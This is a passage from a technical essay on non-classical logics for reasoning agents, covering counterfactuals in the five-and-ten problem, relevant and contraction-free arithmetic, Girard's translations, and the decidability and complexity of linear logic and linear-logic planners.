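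Adding a counterfactual operator to the relevant arithmetic R♯ doesn't remove the worthless conditional in the five-and-ten problem. If the agent provably takes $5, R♯ proves A = 10 → U = 0 by way of the equation 5 = 10. In any model of R♯, U = 0 is therefore true in every world where A = 10, however remote. If a counterfactual depends only on worlds where its antecedent is true, A = 10 > U = 0 is then true too. Ciardelli and Liu prove more generally, for their own logics, that if the consequent holds wherever the antecedent does, the counterfactual holds everywhere. To avoid this result, we would also need worlds that violate R♯.

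Huang and Wen allow impossible worlds and sort them into layers. Some obey classical logic but violate truths about the nature of things. In one of these, gold has atomic number 50 instead of 79, and we can still reason classically about whether it would be a metal. In other worlds, called "anti-logical", the model assigns a truth value to each formula separately, so A can be true while "A or B" is false. Because of these worlds, a contradiction no longer counterfactually implies every statement. But their basic system also has models that select no world for an impossible antecedent, which makes counterfactuals with that antecedent vacuously true again. A stronger version requires at least one world for every antecedent.

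The drawback is that someone has to stipulate what is true in the selected worlds. Huang and Wen's logic contains no arithmetic, so "the agent takes $10" can be a simple statement that is true in a world where classical logic holds. If PA proves that the agent takes $5, that world can't satisfy all the axioms of PA, and the logic doesn't determine which of them fails. If we stipulate that the payoff rule still holds there, the agent would have got $10. But Huang and Wen point out that even necessary truths may fail under such a supposition, just as "water is H₂O" fails if we suppose that water is something else. The payoff rule could fail too, so the logic also allows a model in which the agent would have got nothing.

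The two copies in the prisoner's dilemma raise the same difficulty. If we suppose that a program which in fact defects had cooperated, we have to decide whether the other copy would have cooperated too. Cooperating earns 2 if the other copy would have cooperated and 0 if it wouldn't have. Both answers have models with impossible worlds, so the agent can't use the logic to choose between them. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic are violated when a deterministic program returns something other than its actual output, and how this affects other programs. They are not sure that these questions are meaningful, or that there is a satisfactory general method for answering them.

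## What can no longer be said or proved?

An agent whose logic drops some rules can no longer express or prove what depended on them. In linear logic, this makes it hard to describe even some simple actions, such as wiping a table that has nothing on it.

### Testing for absence

Suppose a robot should wipe a table only if none of three blocks, a, b and c, is on it. The state contains the fact "dirty" and, for each block on the table, a fact such as table(a). The formula !(dirty ⊸ clean) leaves out the condition, and no formula that uses only these facts can add it. In linear logic, if Γ ⊢ A, then Γ, B ⊢ A ⊗ B, so a plan that works in one state still works if the state contains one more fact. If the robot can wipe the empty table, it can therefore also wipe the table with a on it. The same property let the plan for three blocks preserve on(b, c) without a frame axiom.

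The situation calculus can express the condition as "there is no x such that table(x, s)", which has the same length however many blocks there are.

The usual repair in linear logic, which Chrpa and colleagues describe, gives each fact a twin that represents its absence. Let off(a) mean that a is not on the table. Every state then contains exactly one of table(a) and off(a), and each action that changes one has to change the other:

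- take(x): !(table(x) ⊸ off(x))
- put(x): !(off(x) ⊸ table(x))
- wipe: !(dirty ⊗ off(a) ⊗ off(b) ⊗ off(c) ⊸ clean ⊗ off(a) ⊗ off(b) ⊗ off(c))

The formula for wiping now has eight facts instead of two, and each additional block adds two more. States grow too, because they need an entry for every possible fact, not just the true ones. In the blocks world, the tower's starting state had six facts, and with twins it would have sixteen entries. With ten blocks, a state has at most 21 true facts but would need 121 entries.

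The blocks world already contained two facts of this kind, "x is clear" and "the hand is empty". Each can rule out all the blocks at once because at most one block can be on x or in the hand. A table can hold many blocks, so each block needs a separate fact to record that it is not on the table.

### Duplicate facts, amounts and conditional effects

Twins also prevent a second copy of red(a) when an agent paints block a twice. The painting action becomes !((red(a) ⊕ notred(a)) ⊸ red(a)), and either red(a) or notred(a) is enough to prove its left-hand side.

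Amounts cause a similar difficulty. If each unit of charge in a battery is a separate copy of a fact, no single formula can recharge the battery to exactly ten units. The formula would have to add seven copies to a battery with three and nine to a battery with one, and it cannot check that no further copies are present. Chrpa and colleagues write the amount as a number inside one fact. Recharging is then charge(X) ⊸ charge(10) for any X, and an action that needs three units replaces charge(X) with charge(X − 3) if X is at least 3. The same method would shorten the formula for wiping, since one fact could record how many blocks are on the table. But the counting is then done by arithmetic on X, and linear logic only ensures that the state contains one current value.

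Conditional effects depend on the state. If a switch reverses a lamp, we need one formula for when the lamp is lit and another for when it is dark. The ⊕ in the painting example doesn't help, because it discards the information about which fact was present. If one switch reverses ten lamps, each of the 1,024 combinations of lit and dark lamps needs its own formula.

We can avoid this with a device that Chrpa and colleagues propose for speeding up search, in which one action leaves behind a fact that permits only a particular next action. Pressing the switch uses up the fact "ready" and produces turn(1). Two formulas then deal with the first lamp:

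- !(turn(1) ⊗ lit(1) ⊸ turn(2) ⊗ dark(1))
- !(turn(1) ⊗ dark(1) ⊸ turn(2) ⊗ lit(1))

The other lamps are handled in the same way, and the step for the tenth restores "ready", which the goal and all other actions require. This takes 21 formulas instead of 1,024, although pressing the switch once now takes eleven steps in the plan. The same method would work for the letter in the briefcase. A proof could no longer skip the rule that moves the letter, because the agent could do nothing else until that rule had been applied. Linear logic can therefore describe all these actions, but the descriptions are longer and someone has to work out how to enforce the required steps.

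### Intuitionistic arithmetic

An agent also needs mathematics to work out what programs do. HA, the intuitionistic version of PA, loses very little of it. Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen showed this in 1933 with the double-negation translation, which changes only "or" and "there is":

- "A or B" becomes ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B).
- "There is an x such that A" becomes "not for all x, ¬A".

PA proves a statement exactly when HA proves its translation. For example, excluded middle becomes ¬(¬A ∧ ¬¬A), which holds in intuitionistic logic because ¬A and ¬¬A contradict each other. The translation leaves a PA theorem without "or" or "there is" unchanged, so HA proves it too.

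The statement that a program halts on every input does contain "there is", since it means that for every input x there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped. The translation alone gives only that the program cannot fail to stop. In 1978 Harvey Friedman found a short way to recover the original statement. Let E be "there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped on x", and suppose PA proves E:

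1. By the translation, HA proves (E → ⊥) → ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction.
2. Throughout this proof, replace ⊥ with E and each equation s = t with "s = t or E". The proof remains valid. Even its uses of explosion are fine, because E implies each of the new equations.
3. The last line is now equivalent to (E → E) → E.
4. E → E is trivial, so HA proves E.

Heyting arithmetic and Peano arithmetic prove that the same programs halt on every input. Heyting arithmetic still cannot prove that every program either halts or runs forever, but an agent rarely needs this to calculate a payoff.

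### Relevant arithmetic

Robert Meyer proposed the relevant arithmetic R♯ in the 1970s. In *Arithmetic Formulated Relevantly*, he emphasises that it is easy to show R♯ does not prove 0 = 1, even though the system contains classical arithmetic in translation.

Slaney proves that 0 = 1 is not a theorem of R♯ using only five numbers, with addition and multiplication modulo 5, and three truth values. The third value, besides "true" and "false", is "weakly true", and the negation of a weakly true statement is also weakly true. An equation is weakly true if both sides are equal modulo 5, and false otherwise. Every theorem of R♯ is true or weakly true on this interpretation, but 0 = 1 is false, so R♯ doesn't prove it. Other moduli exclude the remaining false equations. Gödel's second theorem rules out such a simple proof for PA. The proof is possible for R♯ because it shows only that no false equation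 is a theorem, not that the theorems never contradict each other.

If A contains no →, PA proves A exactly when R♯ proves "A or 0 ≠ 0". Since 0 = 0 is a theorem, disjunctive syllogism would let us drop "or 0 ≠ 0" and recover every classical theorem. R♯ doesn't have this rule, but Meyer hoped its theorems would be closed under it anyway.

Friedman and Meyer (1992), in *Whither relevant arithmetic?*, proved that they do not. They used a theorem of PA called QRF, which contains no negation. The argument runs as follows:

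1. Remove from PA the axiom that 0 is not one more than any number. The complex numbers satisfy the remaining axioms, although there −1 + 1 = 0.
2. They even satisfy induction. Any condition that we can define with addition and multiplication holds for finitely many complex numbers or for all but finitely many. If it holds for 0, and for x + 1 whenever it holds for x, it holds for infinitely many. If it failed for some z, it would also fail for z − 1, z − 2 and so on, which is too many exceptions.
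3. Any theorem of R♯ without negation is also a theorem of this kind of weakened arithmetic, so it is true of the complex numbers.
4. QRF is false of the complex numbers, so R♯ does not prove it.

The gap may not matter much for everyday calculations, since Friedman and Meyer note that R♯ readily proves the most conspicuous theorems of PA. Slaney also describes a way to close the gap by adding the axiom that every false equation implies 0 = 1. The system then proves all the classical theorems that don't contain →. But this same axiom allowed the five-and-ten agent to derive any payoff at all for the action it rejects.

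R♯ also leaves many conditionals undecided. In *Models for Substructural Arithmetics*, Restall (2010) considers a version with a rule that infers a statement about all numbers from its infinitely many instances. This version proves or disproves every statement without →, but it proves neither "if 0 = 2, then 0 = 1" nor its negation. Restall constructs models that reject some such irrelevant conditionals, but his method cannot reject both "if 0 = 2, then 0 = 3" and "if 0 = 3, then 0 = 2" in the same model.

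### Arithmetic without contraction

In R♯, 0 = 2 implies 0 = 4. Adding 2 to both sides gives 2 = 4, which together with 0 = 2 gives 0 = 4. Restall points out that this proof uses 0 = 2 twice, so it fails without contraction. According to Slaney, if the logic also lacks weakening, a = b implies c = d only if the two differences are equal. Restall, Slaney and Meyer (1998) note in *Linear Arithmetic Desecsed* the odd consequence that false equations never imply true ones, so 0 = 1 doesn't even imply 0 = 0.

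This restriction still doesn't block the worthless conditional in the five-and-ten problem. The agent supposes U = 10, uses the theorem U = 5 to derive 5 = 10, and from that derives U = 0. This derivation uses the supposition only once, and the differences are equal. The agent can no longer derive U = 15, but U = 0 was the conclusion that misled it.

In *An Exploration of Contraction Free Arithmetic*, Ghosh (2024) studies an arithmetic based on affine logic, which keeps the weakening rule. The form of induction makes a large difference in this arithmetic. PA has induction as an axiom: if φ holds for 0, and φ(x) always implies φ(x + 1), then φ holds for every number. Ghosh replaces this axiom with a rule that applies only when both premises are theorems.

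Ghosh proves that the induction axiom would bring back contraction for every statement B, which would turn the system into PA. Let φ(1) be B, let φ(2) be B ⊗ B, and let φ(x) be trivially true for every other number x. A single B is enough to prove that φ(x) implies φ(x + 1). We use it directly to get from φ(0) to φ(1), and we combine it with the B from φ(1) to get to φ(2). The induction axiom then lets us apply the step twice, although we had only one B to prove it with, and conclude φ(2), which is B ⊗ B.

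With the rule instead of the axiom, contraction fails in general, but equations are still reusable. Ghosh first proves by induction that every equation A satisfies A ⊕ ¬A, the version of excluded middle that affine logic does not provide for all statements. This gives a second copy of A:

1. Assume A once, and divide into cases using the theorem A ⊕ ¬A.
2. In the first case, the theorem supplies another A, so we have A ⊗ A.
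3. In the second case, it supplies ¬A, which contradicts our assumption, and A ⊗ A follows by explosion.

The same argument covers every statement checkable by searching up to a fixed limit. It also gives contraction on the left of the turnstile for statements of the form "some number n passes this check", such as "P is provable".

This supports a report by Beklemishev and Shamkanov, two of Ghosh's three thesis supervisors, that affine arithmetic can reuse provability claims. They had not published a proof. The step that failed in affine logic, merging two uses of □L, is available in this arithmetic. But Löb's theorem also requires a self-referential sentence and the derivability conditions, and Ghosh leaves the corresponding work for Gödel's second theorem to future research.

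Ghosh also measures how much mathematics the system loses. It can prove that a function has a value for every input exactly when the function is primitive recursive, meaning that a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. These functions include addition, multiplication and exponentiation, but not the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any primitive recursive function. PA proves that a program for the Ackermann function halts on every input. Ghosh's system can't, but it can still prove that the program halts on any particular input, by following the computation to its end. An agent that only has to calculate the result of one specific program would therefore lose little.

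### Should arithmetic give up contraction or modus ponens?

Graham Priest suspected that arithmetic without contraction would lose many standard results, so his essay in Inference proposed escaping Löb's theorem by giving up modus ponens instead. Ghosh's later work shows that Priest was partly right, though a system that proves every primitive recursive function total is still useful.

The logician Zach Weber replied in a letter to Inference, agreeing that Löb's theorem and Curry's paradox should receive the same treatment and that doing without contraction faces serious and perhaps insurmountable difficulties. But he thought that giving up modus ponens was just as problematic. Priest's main evidence is that some inconsistent arithmetics prove every arithmetical truth. Logicians proved this by mathematical induction, which uses modus ponens to draw the conclusion from the case for 0 and the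 step from n to n + 1, so Priest cannot rely on the result if modus ponens is invalid.

Weber compared this with Priest's own complaint about Gödel. Priest had objected that Gödel's argument relies on the principle that whatever we prove is true, while showing that a formal system cannot prove this principle about itself. Weber argued that Priest likewise uses modus ponens to show that we can do without it.

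A designer of agents could avoid this objection by using modus ponens to prove the result and then giving the agent a system without it. Weber's other objection is more serious for an agent. When Priest calls every arithmetical truth "provable" in his systems, this means that we can see from outside the system that the statement holds there, not that one can derive it line by line. An agent that searches for proofs has to work inside the system, and to get from the universe's source code to a payoff it must repeatedly infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". Priest also notes that nobody knew whether these arithmetics prove the Henkin sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, so it is unclear whether they would prevent self-fulfilling proofs.

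### Girard's translation

Everything that linear logic loses in these examples comes back if we use the reuse mark freely. Girard's translation turns each intuitionistic formula into a linear one. It leaves atomic formulas and "for all" unchanged and translates the rest as follows, where A and B on the right stand for formulas that we have already translated:

| Intuitionistic | Linear |
|---|---|
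| A → B | !A ⊸ B |
| A ∧ B | A & B |
| A ∨ B | !A ⊕ !B |
| there is an x such that A | there is an x such that !A |
| contradiction (⊥) | 0 |

Under Girard's translation, a conclusion follows from some assumptions in intuitionistic logic exactly when the translated conclusion follows in linear logic from the translated assumptions, each marked with !. For classical logic, we apply the double-negation translation first and then Girard's. We can also translate the axioms of Peano arithmetic this way and mark them with ! as reusable, so linear logic with ! can reproduce all of classical Peano arithmetic.

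The translation preserves every classical proof, including harmful ones such as the five-and-ten derivation. It turns ¬A into !A ⊸ 0, which brings back the vacuous conditional, and it marks □L with !, which lets Löb's proof use □L twice.

Designers can mark the statements of arithmetic and leave dollars and bills unmarked. The agent then keeps correct accounts and has all of classical mathematics. But it can also prove Löb's theorem, so it still needs something like the chicken rule.

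### Rationed reuse in light linear logic

Girard's light linear logic, published in 1998, limits reuse without banning it. It keeps contraction for formulas marked with !, but drops the inferences from !A to A and from !A to !!A. A weaker mark, § ("paragraph"), partly replaces these two rules, but formulas marked with it cannot be copied.

Light linear logic is designed to limit how fast computations grow when we read proofs as programs. A program that doubles the length of a list uses its input twice. If it runs n times, each time on the previous result, the list becomes 2ⁿ times as long. In light linear logic, the doubling program's input needs the mark ! but its output has the mark §, so the output has the wrong type to be the next input and the program cannot run in a loop on its own results. Every program that comes from a proof in this logic runs in polynomial time, meaning that its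 running time is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. Conversely, every function computable in polynomial time has such a proof.

In a set theory based on an affine version of this logic, every condition defines a set. The functions that the theory can prove to have a value for every input are exactly those computable in polynomial time.

The number of possible proofs with at most n symbols grows exponentially with n, so a theory limited to polynomial time cannot prove that a program that lists them all finishes for every n. This would severely restrict the proof-searching agent, which could not prove in general that its own search ends.

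Restricting the ! mark also might not stop provability claims from being reused. In Ghosh's arithmetic, induction made equations reusable without any ! mark. Anyone trying to block Löb's theorem with an arithmetic based on light linear logic would therefore have to check whether its induction rule makes provability claims reusable.

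## How hard is it to find the proofs, and which systems do so?

Light linear logic limits how long a program extracted from a proof can run, but an agent has to find the proof first. We usually measure this difficulty by how much time or memory a computer needs to determine whether a sequent has a proof. The results below concern propositional logics, in which a fact such as "a is on b" is a single letter and each action on each block has its own formula. If we add variables with "for all" and "there is", even classical logic becomes undecidable, which means no algorithm gives the right answer for every sequent.

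### Complexity of the propositional logics

Complexity classes group problems by the resources they require:

- NP: a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, although finding one may take much longer. In coNP, the same holds for a proposed counterexample.
- PSPACE: a polynomial amount of memory is enough, but the computation may take exponential time.
- Tower: the time is at most a tower of powers, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, whose height grows with the length of the input. A tower of five 2s already has almost 20,000 digits.

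A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. *Decision problems for propositional linear logic* (Lincoln, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992) settled most of the cases for linear logic. *Non-Elementary Complexities for Branching VASS, MELL, and Extensions* (Lazić and Schmitz, 2014) determined the complexity of affine logic.

| Logic | Is this sequent provable? | Why |
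|---|---|---|
| Classical | coNP-complete | one row of a truth table is enough to refute a formula |
| Intuitionistic | PSPACE-complete | a proof may have exponentially many branches, but each is short and a computer can check them one at a time |
| Linear, with only ⊗, ⅋ and ⊸ | NP-complete | each connective needs only one step, so proofs are short, but there are many ways to divide the assumptions |
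| Linear, adding & and ⊕ | PSPACE-complete | & and ⊕ give both branches the same assumptions, so proofs can grow exponentially, but each branch stays short |
| Affine, with all connectives and ! | Tower-complete | ! allows unlimited copies, but weakening prevents exact counting |
| Linear, with all connectives and ! | undecidable | proofs can simulate any computer program |

Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1984 that R is undecidable too. Dropping the principle that "A and (B or C)" entails "(A and B) or (A and C)" gives a decidable logic called lattice-R.

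Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for an NP-complete problem. Many researchers also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that some of these problems take exponential time. *30-letnia hipoteza do kosza?* (Kowal, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that an AI system had refuted this hypothesis. A refutation would mean that the worst cases may take less time than researchers had assumed, but it would not by itself provide a polynomial-time method.

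### Action rules as Petri nets

The encoding of planning problems uses only a small part of linear logic, namely ⊗, ⊸ and a ! in front of each action. This part corresponds to Petri nets, diagrams in which "transitions" move tokens between "places". Each kind of fact is a place, each copy of a fact is a token and each action is a transition. Bert's lemonade needs three places, for dollars, quarters and lemonades:

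1. Bert starts with one dollar and one quarter, or (1, 1, 0).
2. Getting change removes the dollar and adds four quarters, which gives (0, 5, 0).
3. Buying the lemonade removes three quarters and adds a lemonade, which gives (0, 2, 1).

The reachability problem is whether a net can get from one distribution of tokens to another. *Resource-Conscious AI Planning with Conjunctions and Disjunctions* (Küngas, 2002) cites Max Kanovich's proof that finding proofs in this part of linear logic is equivalent to reachability. Proof search here is therefore decidable, because an algorithm for reachability has existed since the early 1980s. But in 2021 Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski, and independently Jérôme Leroux, showed that reachability is Ackermann-complete. In the worst case, the time it takes grows like the Ackermann function, which eventually overtakes any tower of the kind above.

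Such simple rules can be this hard because they can multiply tokens. Suppose one action turns one x into two y's and another turns one y into two x's. Every time the agent converts its whole stock, the stock doubles. More elaborate nets produce far larger numbers, and a plan may have to pass through states with that many tokens even if the initial state and the goal contain only a few.

The problem is easier if the goal includes ⊤, as it did for the three blocks. The plan then has to produce the required facts but can leave others over. For Petri nets this is the coverability problem, which needs exponential memory in the worst case. In affine logic every planning problem is of this kind, because weakening can discard the leftovers.

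STRIPS planning is easier still. Each fact is either on the list or not, so n facts allow at most 2ⁿ states, and a planner can guess one action at a time while storing only the current state. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS plan exists is PSPACE-complete. The same limit applies to the linear encoding of the blocks world, where no fact occurs twice. Reachability is therefore extremely hard because it allows unlimited copies of facts, and someone describing a world in linear logic can avoid this difficulty by ensuring that no sequence of actions produces more than a fixed number of facts.

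An opponent makes the problem harder even in this case. According to *Strong planning under uncertainty in domains with numerous but identical elements*, "Robot against Nature" games are EXPTIME-complete even for "well-balanced" actions, which don't let the number of facts grow. EXPTIME-complete problems can be solved in exponential time, but provably not in polynomial time. We can solve such a game by working backwards. We mark the final situations as won, then repeatedly mark every state in which some action leads only to marked states, until nothing changes. This may require going through exponentially many states.

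### Why full linear logic is undecidable

Adding ⊕ makes the logic undecidable. Lincoln and colleagues showed this by describing a simple computer in linear logic. The computer has two counters and a list of numbered states. It can add 1 to either counter, subtract 1 from it, or test whether that counter is 0. Marvin Minsky had shown that machines of this kind can run any program.

Let p, q and r stand for states of the machine, and let the number of copies of the fact a be the value of the first counter. Two of the instructions are then ordinary action rules:

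- Add 1 to a: !(p ⊸ q ⊗ a)
- Subtract 1 from a: !(p ⊗ a ⊸ q)

The test for 0 is harder, since a linear action rule cannot check that a fact is absent. The robot that should wipe only an empty table had the same difficulty. The solution uses a second branch that does nothing except check the counter:

- !(p ⊸ r ⊕ z)
- !(z ⊗ b ⊸ z)
- !(z ⊸ end)

The goal is "end" alone, without ⊤. As in the conditional plan for the candy machine, ⊕ requires a proof for both alternatives. In the branch for r, the machine continues its computation. In the branch for z, the proof can remove every b and then go to "end", but no rule removes an a. If any a is left, this branch cannot reach the goal, so the proof succeeds only if the first counter was 0.

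The whole sequent is provable exactly when the machine can reach "end" with both counters empty. No algorithm can determine this for every machine, since such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem (determining whether a given program ever stops).

Weakening would ruin the test, because the branch for z could then discard the remaining a. This is why affine logic can be decidable while linear logic is not. Linear logic does allow weakening for formulas marked with !, but *Undecidability of Linear Logics without Weakening* (2025) shows that it remains undecidable even if those formulas can't be discarded.

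The agent in the five-and-ten problem reasons about arithmetic, so the choice among these propositional logics makes no difference to decidability. If a sound system can prove, for each program that halts, that it halts, then a method for deciding what the system proves would solve the halting problem. This applies to Peano arithmetic and Heyting arithmetic, and also to Ghosh's affine arithmetic, which can trace any halting computation to its end. An agent without an oracle can therefore only search for proofs up to some length.

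### The dispute over the 1992 proof

Bimbó and Dunn (2022) argue in *Modalities in Lattice-R* that the 1992 proof of undecidability is incomplete and that propositional linear logic is decidable.

Bimbó and Dunn's first objection concerns the cut rule, which chains proofs together. Lincoln and colleagues have to exclude proofs that detour through unrelated formulas before they can read a machine's computation from a proof. Their argument replaces each cut with cuts on simpler formulas, but Bimbó and Dunn give an example in which the new cut is on the same formula as the old one. The 1992 paper uses an induction on the "size of proofs" here without defining size. Bimbó and Dunn call it possible, "perhaps, even plausible", that someone could complete the argument. The paper's presentation does have a gap, but there are other proofs that linear logic can do without cuts, beginning with Girard's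 own.

Bimbó and Dunn's second objection is that the sequent proofs describe a machine running backwards. A sequent proof starts from simple sequents such as "end ⊢ end" and builds up to the sequent we want, so the machine's last state comes first. As evidence, they take a small machine, add a state that it can never reach from its initial state, and show that linear logic still proves a sequent about that state.

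This doesn't seem to damage the argument. The sequent about the extra state means that the machine would finish if it started there, which is true. Undecidability requires only that a sequent be provable exactly when the machine finishes from the given starting point, so the order in which we write the steps of the proof doesn't matter.

Bimbó and Dunn also give a proof of decidability. They translate linear logic into lattice-R, which allows contraction for every formula, and count the contractions in the shortest lattice-R proofs. They use these counts to limit how often a proof in linear logic may copy a marked formula. With such a limit, a computer could try every possible proof. But in the encoding of the machine, the number of copies of an instruction is the number of times the machine carries it out. If the limit were correct, we could calculate in advance how many steps any machine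 needs to finish, which would solve the halting problem. The decidability and undecidability results therefore can't both be right. In their afterword, Bimbó and Dunn say that no referee pointed out a mistake in their paper in six or seven years.

In 2019, Yannick Forster and Dominique Larchey-Wendling used a computer to check a proof that intuitionistic linear logic is undecidable. Larchey-Wendling describes the steps in *The logic of Bunched Implications is undecidable, mechanized in Rocq*. The proof begins with the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle about matching strings of symbols that no algorithm can solve in general. It translates this puzzle into a question about machines with stacks, then about counter machines, and finally about provability in a small part of intuitionistic linear logic. To show that a provable sequent corresponds to a machine that finishes, the proof uses a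 mathematical model of the logic, so it doesn't depend on the step that Bimbó and Dunn found missing in 1992. Classical linear logic proves the same sequents for formulas this simple, so it is undecidable too.

Bimbó and Dunn also reject the computer-checked proof, because of the direction of its computations. They accept its result that the halting problem is undecidable for machines that must empty their counters, but they dispute the translation into logic. The computer has checked that translation too, so the evidence strongly favours undecidability.

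Mistaken proofs of decidability are not unusual in this field. The logic of bunched implications combines linear and intuitionistic connectives and is closely related to separation logic, from which Hill and colleagues took their frame rule. Logicians believed for more than twenty years that it was decidable, and several published proofs of this. In March 2026, Galatos, Jipsen, Knudstorp and Ramanayake proved that it is undecidable, overturning some of their own earlier claims. The logic has no reuse mark, but they found formulas that imitate one well enough to store a machine's instructions. Larchey-Wendling then checked one of their two arguments by computer, the one that uses the same branching counter machines as the 1992 proof.

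### Is linear logic without & and ⊕ decidable?

If we remove & and ⊕ but keep !, the test for 0 no longer works, because the proof has no second branch that starts with the same counters. For more than three decades, it was an open question whether the remaining logic, MELL (multiplicative-exponential linear logic), is decidable. In 2015, Bimbó published a proof that it is. Straßburger (2019), in *On the Decision Problem for MELL*, found several mistakes in the proof, including a serious one that he saw no obvious way to repair. Bimbó and Dunn replied that he had misunderstood the argument.

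MELL is equivalent to branching vector addition systems, which generalise Petri nets. An ordinary net carries out a single sequence of steps, but in the branching version two separate computations can merge, and their tokens are added. The rule for proving A ⊗ B similarly joins a proof of A from Γ and a proof of B from Δ into one proof from Γ, Δ.

*Solving the Reachability Problem for Branching Vector Addition Systems* (2026), which appeared in July, presents an algorithm for these systems, which makes MELL decidable. The algorithm carries out two searches at the same time:

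1. One search goes through all possible computations, looking for one that reaches the target.
2. The other looks for an "invariant", a set of configurations that no rule can leave and that does not contain the target. If the system starts inside such a set, it can never reach the target.

The paper proves that whenever the target is unreachable, a semilinear invariant exists, meaning one that can be described by a finite list of starting points and repeatable steps. One of the two searches must therefore succeed. This argument gives no upper bound on how long the search takes, and Lazić and Schmitz had already shown that MELL is at least as hard as the problems in Tower.

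Specialists haven't settled the question, though. In September 2026, Bizière, Leroux and Sutre (2026) still described the general reachability problem as open in *Bridging the Gap Between Plain VASS and Branching VASS*. Their paper, which extends a conference paper from earlier that year, gives a method for computing everything a branching system can reach if it has at most two counters, or at most five if it has only one state. If the July proof is correct, Bimbó was right that MELL is decidable, but the new proof uses a quite different method.

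### Dividing the resources in a planner

Worst-case results don't determine how a planner performs on ordinary problems. One practical difficulty, which arises even without ! or ⊕, is that to prove A ⊗ B, a prover has to divide the available facts between A and B. The six facts in our three-block starting state can be divided in 64 ways at a single step, and the prover may have to choose again at every later step.

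The order of the proof steps also matters. Suppose a robot has the single resource at(b) ⊗ tagged(b), meaning it is at landmark b and has tagged it. The goal is the same two facts in the opposite order, tagged(b) ⊗ at(b). A prover that splits the goal first fails, because it has to give the whole resource to one half and leave nothing for the other. To succeed, it has to split the resource first. Kortik and Saranli use this example in *Linear Planning Logic* to show how much a prover has to try before it finds a proof that is obvious to us.

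Programming languages based on linear logic avoid the problem by restricting the formulas. In Lolli, the best-known of them, a rule can have only one fact as its result. Chrpa and colleagues conclude that these languages are unsuitable for planning, because an action often produces several facts. Picking up block a, for example, produces both holding(a) and clear(a). General provers for linear logic allow such actions, but in 2009 Chrpa and colleagues described the existing ones as "very slow and practically almost unusable".

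Kortik and Saranli's 2014 language extends the one behind Lolli so that a rule can have several results. Its prover gives all the facts to the first part of the goal and passes on whatever is left, so the facts don't have to be divided in advance. If the first part needs only one half of a resource such as at(b) ⊗ tagged(b), the other half remains available, so the prover can start from the goal without running into the failure above.

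Kortik and Saranli tried the planner on a task for RHex, a six-legged robot with a camera. The robot moves between coloured landmarks and has to tag some and leave others untagged. It can run on smooth paths, can only walk on rough ones and cannot cross mud, and it finds a landmark by turning on the spot until the camera sees it. In the simplest version, the robot starts at one landmark and has to tag another, and the proof gives the plan "walk there, then tag it". They wanted to show that such planning is feasible on a robot, and left it to later work to measure exactly how much their method reduces search.

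### Planning with Petri nets

Küngas's planner avoids much of this search by translating action rules into a Petri net. The net contains only the actions, so the order in which a prover splits formulas no longer matters. In one of his examples, a robot has to fill a box with seven balls. It can move to a ball, take it, put it in the box, and declare the box full once it contains seven.

The planner builds a tree of the states that the robot can reach. After the robot has moved, taken a ball and stored it, the state is the same as at the start, except that the box contains one more ball. The planner detects that the robot can repeat these three actions forever and replaces the number of balls with the symbol ω, meaning "as many as you like", which keeps the tree finite. The plan is then to repeat the three actions seven times and declare the box full.

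The symbol ω also loses information. If the robot stored two balls at a time, the tree would contain the same ω, even though the box could never contain exactly seven balls. Küngas notes that the method therefore can't detect every sequence of actions a plan might need. It is reliable for coverability but not for reachability. For actions with uncertain outcomes, the planner combines the tree with a game-playing method so that the plan covers every possible outcome.

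Another way to reduce the search is to write restrictions on it into the formulas. For example, it is pointless for a crane to pick up a box it has just put down. Chrpa and colleagues give each action a fact that records whether the agent may currently perform it. Putting the box down changes the fact for picking it up to "blocked", and some other action can later unblock it. The prover needs no special instructions, because a blocked action lacks one of its preconditions. But whoever writes the description must make sure that these restrictions never exclude the only plan.

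### Comparison with mainstream planners

Chrpa and colleagues report that RAPS, a linear-logic planner, produced "very interesting results" compared with the most successful planners in the 2002 International Planning Competition, especially on Depots, a set of problems about transporting and stacking crates.

Classical logic had done better in the competition itself. SATPLAN, which won the category for optimal plans at the two competitions before Chrpa and colleagues' paper, looks for a plan with a fixed number of steps. It writes the problem as a formula of classical propositional logic, with a separate letter for each fact at each step, and gives it to a fast general-purpose program that checks whether such formulas can be true. If no plan of that length exists, it allows one more step and tries again. The formula has to state what each action leaves unchanged, which linear logic was supposed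 to make unnecessary, but such programs handle long formulas well.

Chrpa and colleagues thought linear logic could be useful for problems that involve time and resources, because planners like SATPLAN seemed difficult to extend to such problems. A system can also search with a fast planner and use the logic only to check the result, as Hill and colleagues did with their proof-carrying plans. Checking is much easier than searching because the checker follows only one proof.
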